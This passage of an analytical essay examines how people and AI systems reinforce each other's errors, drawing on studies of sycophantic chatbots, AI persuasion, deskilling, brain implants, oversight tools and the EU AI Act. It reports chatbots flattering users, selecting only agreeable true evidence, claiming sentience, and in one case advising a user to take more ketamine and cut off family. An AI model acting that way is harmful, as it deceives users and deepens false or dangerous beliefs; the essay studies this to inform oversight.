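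Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that agreement can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose users hold various hypotheses h with probabilities p(h). A user tells the chatbot her current guess, and it replies with an example d that fits the guess instead of one drawn from the world. Averaged over all the guesses that users might make and the examples they might get, their beliefs afterwards are the same as before:

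E[p(h | d)] = p(h).

Users as a group learn nothing, even though each one becomes surer of her guess as she sees one example after another that fits it. Her only mistake is to assume that the examples don't depend on what she said.

Batista and Griffiths tested this on 557 people, who had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12, which fits the guess, or 2-8-14, which refutes it. The examples came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 under different instructions:

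| What the chatbot did | People who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5 per cent |
| Showed examples that contradicted the guess | 14.1 per cent |
| Praised the participant's thinking | 11.8 per cent |
| Showed examples that fitted the guess | 8.4 per cent |
| Chose examples without special instructions | 5.9 per cent |

By default, the chatbot did no better than one told to confirm people's guesses, and it raised their confidence by a similar amount. The task took most people about five minutes and had no consequences for them, and more people dropped out of the random group than any other. Still, a fivefold difference is large, and it came only from the choice of examples, since every example obeyed the rule.

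The effects of longer conversations are known mainly from a simulation. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user who is unsure whether, for example, a vaccine is safe. In each round, she says which way she is leaning. With probability π, the chatbot replies with whatever would most support her view, true or not. Otherwise, it reports a randomly chosen piece of true evidence.

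They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π. Even with π at 0.1, more users reached 99 per cent certainty of something false than with an impartial chatbot. When π was 1, half of the users did. A chatbot that made random false claims, unrelated to what the user had said, did less damage at every value of π.

Restricting the chatbot to true evidence and warning the user about flattery both helped, but neither solved the problem. A chatbot that can report only true evidence can still choose the evidence that suits the user. Warnings worked best against extreme flattery, which the user could detect, and less well against a chatbot that flattered her only some of the time. Warned users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to invented evidence, probably because selection is harder to notice. The simulated user has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult, so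 the results don't show how often real people would be misled.

Flattery also has a slower feedback loop, through training. Cheng's participants rated the flattering answers better, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings may therefore make them more flattering without intending to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering, and later said one likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

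### Delusional spirals

The most alarming evidence comes from individual cases. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He began to suspect the chatbot was flattering him but continued anyway. The Human Line Project, a support organisation, has documented almost 300 cases of people who became convinced of strange beliefs after long conversations with chatbots.

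*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 users whom the conversations had reportedly harmed. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of flattery, and in 21 per cent the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. About 15 per cent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

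One log shows how output becomes input. The user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality, pasted the text into new conversations and kept revising it. The chatbot then told the user that the text had caused "emergent behavior".

These logs can't show how common such spirals are or what causes them. Moore and colleagues chose people who reported harm and had no comparison group, so flattery may be just as common in conversations that end well. Conversations ran much longer after messages of romantic interest, but someone who was already absorbed might both write more and invite such messages. The experiments and the cases partly support each other, since the experiments show that agreement can make people surer of a mistake and the cases show how extreme a mistaken belief can become. Nobody has shown experimentally that a chatbot can make a healthy person delusional,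 and it would be unethical to try.

It is also unclear which part of a chatbot's behaviour causes the harm. *Characterizing the spiral* notes that people use "sycophancy" for any of four behaviours, which are endorsing a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, and mirroring the user's emotions. It suggests that feeling understood may draw people in regardless of what the chatbot says. If so, most of the danger could remain even after a company removed the compliments.

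### Losing the ability to recover alone

In the model, each side corrects 30 per cent of its own error per round. People who rely on an AI for long enough may lose some of that ability, as the plant operators Bainbridge described lost skills they no longer practised. Gutoreva and colleagues warn that independent judgement might eventually take too much effort to regain. They blame delegation without clear boundaries, not the use of AI itself.

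Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, and changes in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

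Even a modest loss could matter in a coupled system. Suppose b is 0.2, which was safe when the person kept 0.7 of their own error each round, but the person now keeps 0.9. The shared error then grows by about 2 per cent per round in the long run. So a pair that corrected its mistakes at first could later start to amplify them, even though the AI had not changed and the person trusted it no more than before.

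### Persuasion

People can also give an AI a position to argue for, whereas a flattering chatbot has none of its own. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, reports a test of how well AI argues for a position. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

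The AI's advantage came largely from its speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also reports that factual detail matters most, while studies disagree about whether tailoring messages to the individual helps.

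People's sense of whether the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims in the conversation. In a separate experiment, the AI also raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. This suggests people recover from a single conversation. But someone who talks to the same AI every day wouldn't get that long a break, and nobody has measured what repeated persuasion does over months.

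### Conversations and combinations that correct mistakes

Persuasion can also weaken false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked more than 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

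This was a randomised experiment, with a control group that talked to the AI about something else, so its evidence is at least as strong as the evidence on flattery. The result is remarkable because many psychologists had thought that facts hardly change such beliefs. But the researchers had told the AI to disagree, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether the AI weakened or strengthened a belief depended on instructions from outside the conversation, and a believer who opens a chatbot at home won't normally tell it to prove him wrong.

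An AI can also help people correct one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups in Britain write down their views on a divisive question. A language model drafted a statement that the whole group might support, the members criticised it, and the model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. That doesn't mean they were more accurate, since a group can agree on a mistake. But the members wrote down their opinions before seeing any AI output, so the model worked from several independent views.

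Independent views also allow errors to cancel out. If a person and an AI both typically miss by 10, and we average their estimates, the typical error of the average is

10 × √((1 + ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With unrelated errors (ρ = 0) the average misses by about 7. With ρ = 0.8 it misses by 9.5, so the second opinion is almost worthless, and with ρ = −0.5 it misses by only 5.

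Steyvers and colleagues (2022) found this kind of benefit in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* when they combined people's and image classifiers' judgements of distorted photographs. A person and a classifier together could do better than two people or two classifiers, because people and machines tended to make different mistakes. Neither had influenced the other. Combining them would probably have helped less if one had partly copied the other, as the AI copied Everett's doctors, so a hybrid can become less accurate as its members come to agree.

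### Independence, disagreement, pace and outside facts

Independence seems to matter most, and one side's independence may be enough. Suppose the person takes on a share a of the AI's error, and the AI takes on a share c of the person's. With each side keeping 0.7 of its own error, a shared error grows only if

a × c > 0.09.

A trusting user with a = 0.6 would be safe with an AI for which c = 0.1, but not with one for which c = 0.2. If the AI ignores the user's opinions, c is zero and the error can't keep growing, however much the user trusts the AI. The AI can still mislead people if it has a lasting bias, as the network in the face experiment did, but the damage has a limit that depends on the size of that bias.

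Disagreement helps when it brings new information. In the number game, examples that contradicted people's guesses worked less than half as well as random ones. Perhaps an example chosen to refute one guess does little to suggest a better one. So making a sycophantic chatbot argue with everything its user says probably isn't the best remedy.

Pace matters because it determines how many rounds pass before anyone checks the result. In the earlier pair with b = 0.4, the shared error grows by 10 per cent per round. If each check against an outside fact, such as a test result or a friend's objection, removes 70 per cent of the error, then checking every ten rounds shrinks the error by about a fifth from one check to the next, while checking every 20 rounds lets it double. A faster connection between the person and the AI could therefore cause errors to grow in a hybrid that had been correcting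 them, unless the checks also came more often.

An outside fact also has to reach the person and change their mind. Chandra's truthful chatbot shows that facts don't help much if the AI selects them to suit the user. People may also fail to learn from facts they see for themselves. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes an experiment in which people treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease, after an AI had labelled half the patients as more likely to respond to the treatment. The participants, including physicians, struggled to learn from results that contradicted the labels.

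No experiment has varied all four features together, so their relative importance is uncertain. The evidence is strongest for independence, which made a large difference in the number game, and weakest for pace. Hackenburg and colleagues found an AI less persuasive when they slowed it down, but they also shortened its messages, and they didn't measure whether people's beliefs became more accurate.

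### Interfaces that write to the brain

Nobody has tested an interface that writes an AI's suggestions into a brain, so any claim about its effect on errors is conjecture. Such an interface might make a person take on a larger share of the AI's error, because they would have less chance to recognise a suggestion as coming from outside. It might also allow many more rounds of exchange between the person and the AI between outside checks.

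Engineers could try to reduce the risk by limiting how much the AI can write to the brain and where. niplav, who isn't a neuroscientist, doubts this would be enough, since the brain isn't divided into separate modules. niplav also points out that tighter limits would make the connection less useful.

Even if an interface only read from the brain, the person and the AI would still influence each other, because the AI's answers would reach the person through a screen. A chatbot that could detect unspoken doubts might use them to correct its user's mistakes, or to flatter the user more precisely.

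Writing to the brain might also help, because an accurate AI might teach people this way faster than the accurate algorithm taught them to judge moving dots. But users would need some way to know the AI was accurate. The people in that experiment didn't realise how much the biased algorithm had influenced them, even though they could see every answer it gave.

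## Whether a merged system can be tested, corrected and stopped, and by whom

Checking a hybrid against outside facts helps only if someone can act on the result. Engineers have powerful ways to correct software, and these are faster and more reliable than the ways societies correct people. Some methods that work on the person or the software alone don't work on the combination.

### Tools for software and tools for people

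Engineers can copy an AI, test the copies thousands of times, inspect its internal workings, retrain it, go back to an earlier version or shut it down. Copying is especially useful for finding rare failures. If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives, when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes 30,000 tests without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 similar cases. A company could run those tests overnight on 30,000 copies of an AI. A person who took 20 tests a day would need more than four years, and by then both the person and the AI they worked with would have changed.

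The evidence on implanted interfaces also comes from small groups of patients, some of which overlap (Tu, 2026). Tu, who reviewed this evidence for medical harms such as wound complications, concludes that no single test can establish long-term safety. If none of 30 patients has a particular complication, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent. The rate of bad decisions made by a patient and an AI together would be even harder to measure, because it would also depend on the task and the version of the AI.

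Nobody can copy a person, restore them to an earlier state or switch them off. Societies instead influence people through laws, liability for damage, persuasion and the threat of dismissal. The table shows how well both kinds of tool would probably work as humans and AI become more closely coupled, though its last column is conjecture.

| Tool | Person approves the AI's actions | Person steers the AI's text | Implant only reads | Implant also writes |
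|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and repeated tests | Work on the AI, and many people can review the same case | Work on the AI, but results vary with the user | Work on recorded brain signals | Can't reproduce how the brain reacts |
| Inspection | Covers the AI and the approvals | Covers the AI and the drafts | Covers the AI and the signals | May not show where a wish came from |
| Retraining and rollback | Correct the AI | Correct the AI, but the user keeps what she learned | Correct the AI, but the user may have to readapt | May leave changes in the brain |
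| Shutdown | Easy | Easy, if the user can still work alone | Takes away an ability | Takes away an ability and may change moods |
| Law and liability | Work if the person had a real choice | Work | Work if records show who did what | Doubtful if the AI caused the intention |
| Persuasion | Works | Competes with the AI's influence | Competes with the AI's influence | The AI might block it |
| Dismissal | Easy | Easy | Leaves the question of who keeps the implant | Leaves the same question |

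The tools for software get weaker from left to right because the hybrid's behaviour depends increasingly on one particular person. In the experiment with happy and sad faces, engineers could have restored an earlier version of the network in seconds, but the people would have kept the bias they had learned from it.

The tools for controlling people get weaker for a different reason. Punishing people makes sense only if they are responsible for what they did. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) draws on a philosophical theory that excuses people whose actions result from direct manipulation of the brain. Anyone with an implant that can alter brain activity could offer that excuse, and a court might be unable to tell whether it was true.

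### Being able to reset a machine or to blame a person

An AI without a human partner is easier to correct. A company that finds a dangerous habit in its model can replace every copy by the next morning, but if 1,000 employees have the habit, it has to retrain them, and they may forget the training. *On Controllability of AI* divides methods of control into those that limit what an AI can do, such as an off switch, and those that shape what it wants. It predicts that the limits will be temporary at best, and says designers probably need to build in the right motives from the start. Designers can't do this for the person in a merged system, whose motives already exist.

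But a person can answer for a decision and can refuse an order. Suppose an official needs 100 people to help falsify an election, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994.

If the official uses 100 copies of one AI that all respond alike, the chance that any of them will refuse is only 5 per cent. Developers could train the AI to refuse almost every time, which would make it safer than the people. However, anyone able to retrain it could also remove the refusal from every copy at once. A hundred hybrids would keep the human advantage of deciding separately only as long as their AIs didn't persuade them all to take the same view.

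Tests can reveal a failure before it hurts anyone, and liability gives someone a reason to look for failures the tests missed. An organisation that wants both should couple the person and the AI loosely enough that it can replace the AI without harming the person and can tell which of them made a decision.

### When stopping means surgery

Stopping an implant can take away something its user depends on. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had electrodes on her brain that recorded its activity. An algorithm learned from the recordings and warned her when a seizure was likely, so she could take medicine in time. She told researchers that the device became "as dependable as time itself", according to the Miami Herald, and she felt she had become one with it.

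In 2013 NeuroVista, the company that made the device, ran out of money and advised the participants in its trial to have their implants removed. According to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted by jmason.ie (2024), Leggett and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy her implant. She was the last participant to give it up, against her will. Keeping it might not have helped for long, because its battery lasted only three years.

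Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, use Leggett's case to ask whether such mergers raise human rights issues. In their view, removing the device robbed her of capacities to act that it had given her. This is one person's experience, and Cook had led the trial, but it shows that close dependence doesn't require an AI that writes to the brain. Leggett's implant only read signals and gave her a warning. It greatly increased her control over her life, but it also gave a company's investors the power to end that control.

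An implant can also stop working without anyone deciding to stop it. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* on the Argus II, an implant that gave blind people a crude form of vision. Barbara Campbell was changing trains in the New York subway when hers beeped and permanently stopped working. Its manufacturer, Second Sight, later stopped supporting the device, leaving more than 350 people with implants that hardly anyone could repair.

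Doctors face conflicting duties when a patient asks them to remove an implant, even if money isn't the problem. *The ethics of explantation* points out that removal is both an operation and the end of a treatment. A patient has the right to end a treatment, but a surgeon shouldn't perform a harmful operation. In the extreme case of a total artificial heart, removing the implant at the patient's request would amount to killing them.

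Leggett had the reverse problem, because she wanted to keep her implant. Some ethicists call removing an implant against the patient's wishes "forced explantation" and consider it a violation of bodily integrity. The systematic review *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* argues that this view overlooks doctors' duty to avoid unnecessary harm. That argument is strong when an implant causes an infection or mania, but much weaker when the company has run out of money.

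*Consent in flux* proposes that ethics committees first ask whether the patient depends on the device or experiences it as part of themselves and, if so, weigh the danger of leaving it in against the harm of removing it. This is sensible, but an implant that writes to the brain would complicate the comparison if it influenced the patient's wish to keep it. The doctors who treated the manic man with deep brain stimulation asked him to decide while the device was off. Someone whose implant had become part of their thinking might be unable to decide with it off.

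Engineers could make some of these choices easier by keeping an implant's functions separate. If a paralysed person uses one device both to move a cursor and to receive an AI's advice, it should be possible to switch off the advice and leave the cursor working. Companies could also set aside money for repairs and batteries before they implant anyone.

### Control by the person, the manufacturer, the employer and the state

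Consider again the airport guard whose augmentation alerts him to possible threats. Suppose that it is an implant, that the airport paid for it, and that it compares travellers' faces with a government list of wanted people. Small changes to this arrangement would shift control from one party to another:

| Change | Who gains control | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer can update the software remotely | The manufacturer | The guard, who may not know what has changed |
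| The guard can refuse updates | The guard | The manufacturer, which can't repair a known fault |
| The airport can see which alerts he ignored | The airport | The guard, who may stop using his own judgement |
| The government can add names without giving reasons | The government | The guard and the airport |
| Investigators can read the implant's records after a wrongful arrest | The state, and the guard if the records clear him | The manufacturer |

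None of these parties should always have control. Most travellers would want the manufacturer to remotely fix a fault that causes wrongful arrests, even if the guard preferred the old version. They would be less happy if the same connection let a hacker or a foreign government decide whom he stopped.

The guard is also in a weaker position than an employee with a company laptop. The employee can return the laptop on the afternoon he resigns, but the guard may need brain surgery to remove the implant, or a support contract he can't afford if he keeps it. The harder it is for him to leave, the more power his employer has over him. A contract that guaranteed support after he left would give him back some of that power, but the airport would have to pay for it.

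### Implants and political repression

A government might also use implants to stay in power. niplav cites a 2020 post in which a writer called Jack suggests that brain-computer interfaces could contribute to a stable, worldwide totalitarian state.

Brain implants could block some of the ways dictatorships end. People who hate the government usually hide it, so rulers don't know whom to arrest, and rulers depend on soldiers who may refuse an order. In Leipzig in October 1989, East German security forces stood by while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. An implant that detected hostility could expose opponents before they organised. One that wrote to the brain might make soldiers obey, so rulers would no longer depend on many people who could each refuse. If the regime ruled the whole world, no foreign enemy could overthrow it either.

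The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists surveillance, coercion and military use among the risks of neurotechnology. The stronger argument, that neurotechnology could make a dictatorship permanent, has weaknesses. Present implants mostly decode attempted movements and are far from being able to detect disloyalty, and a government would have to operate on millions of people to implant them.

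The detector would also make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 people in a million are plotting against the government, and that the implant correctly classifies 95 per cent of plotters and 95 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 950 plotters and 49,950 innocent people, so fewer than 2 in 100 of those flagged would be plotters. A ruthless government might arrest everyone flagged anyway, and fear of the implant might deter people even if it barely worked.

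Such a government would have simpler options, though. It can already search people's messages and track their phones, and it could replace disobedient soldiers with armed robots instead of operating on them. Implants would also create a new danger for the ruler, because the technicians who ran them could turn the army against him. Implanting the technicians too would leave the same problem, since someone would have to control their implants.

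These weaknesses make the argument a poor forecast. It works better as a reason to prohibit compulsory implants early, because people who had already accepted them would find it harder to object.

### Meaningful human control

The guard may be in the loop but have little control over whom he arrests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to specify what control would require in such a case. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where many governments and campaigners accepted it as a principle before anyone had defined it precisely.

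They propose two necessary conditions. The first, *tracking*, means that the system reliably responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if those reasons or facts had been different. They give the example of software trained to tell wolves from huskies, which did well on its test pictures only because most of the wolves were standing in snow. The software was tracking the snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

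*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person doesn't have to be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

The guard and his AI could fail either condition. If the AI learned from photographs of wanted people taken mostly in poor light, it might tend to flag badly lit faces. It would then catch some criminals in a dim corridor but miss the same ones in daylight, so it would fail to track the facts, much as the wolf detector did. An accurate AI could still fail to track the guard's reasons. If its alert reached him as a sudden conviction that a traveller was dangerous, he might arrest her before noticing that she was 20 years younger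 than the wanted woman.

The tracing condition can fail if neither the engineers nor the guard meets both parts of it. The engineers may know that most alerts are false but assume that the guard makes the decision. The guard may accept that the decision is his but believe that the alerts are nearly always right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that such a system isn't under meaningful human control. The airport could close the gap by teaching the guard how often the alerts are wrong.

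The conditions are useful because they replace a slogan with questions an investigator can ask. They also shift attention away from the moment of decision. For instance, an engineer can improve tracking by changing the surroundings, such as by giving self-driving cars a separate lane if they can't deal safely with cyclists, or by lighting the airport better.

But a hybrid can meet both conditions without the person inside it having control. The theory leaves open whose reasons the system should track, and tracing requires only one suitably informed person anywhere in the chain. The airport's head of security could satisfy both conditions while the guard merely did what the implant prompted him to do. Control can also serve bad goals. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it.

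### The moral crumple zone

If the guard arrests the wrong traveller, the newspapers will probably blame him. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares people in the guard's position to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a failure over which they had limited control, and so protects the technology's reputation.

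Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them wrongly pulled the nose up. The angle became so steep that the computer rejected the readings and stopped warning of a stall. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the computer accepted the readings again and the warning resumed. News reports concentrated on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

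Elish argues that designers and managers also influenced what happened, and that the nearest operator tends to get more than a fair share of the blame. She doesn't claim that the pilots made no mistakes. Operators aren't unfairly blamed after every accident. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, reports blamed the software. The technicians had no way of knowing that it had failed, and investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public.

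Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's ordinary automatic braking was off. After Elish wrote, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, while the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was partly to blame because she had been distracted by her phone, but people are bad at the job she was doing, and someone else had disabled the automatic braking.

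People with implants might even volunteer to take the blame for the device's errors. *Consent in flux* lists such self-blame as one sign that a patient has come to experience the device as part of themselves. The more a device feels that way, the less likely its user may be to report a fault. Someone could also unjustly blame an implant for a crime that was entirely their own idea.

Records could help with both problems if they showed what came from the brain signal and what the AI added. But the manufacturer would normally hold these records and have an interest in the outcome, so an independent investigator would need access to them, as in the last row of the table about the guard.

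### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known law requiring human oversight of AI. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and manufacturers must design these so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
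- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For some systems that identify people remotely, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

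These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by safety laws. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date would normally apply to the AI in a medical implant.

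The same regulation also weakened organisations' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They now only have to take measures to support that understanding. This matters for Article 14 because staff need to understand AI well enough to know when to press the stop button.

Article 14 fits the loosest hybrids best, because it treats the overseer and the AI as separate. If the person using an implant also oversees it, the AI may influence the judgement that is supposed to check it. The "safe state" is also hard to define for someone who depends on the device. Switching off Leggett's implant would have been safe for the machine, but she would have gone back to having seizures without warning.

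Article 5 of the Act is more relevant to an implant that writes to the brain. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's introductory text mentions that machine-brain interfaces could make such manipulation easier. Even with the ban, a victim would have to find out that they had been manipulated.

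Laws written for neurotechnology mostly protect the privacy of brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws in 2024.

UNESCO's member states adopted a broader Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It urges governments to protect mental privacy, provide fair access to treatment and prevent misuse by businesses and employers, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It also warns about products that influence behaviour or encourage dependency. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes that the Recommendation covers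 devices from design to disposal but isn't legally binding.

The guard could use these principles to argue against an employer who wanted to read his mind, and in Chile he might win in court. Leggett would have had a harder time using them, because a privacy law might have stopped NeuroVista from selling her recordings but wouldn't have provided the money for a new battery.
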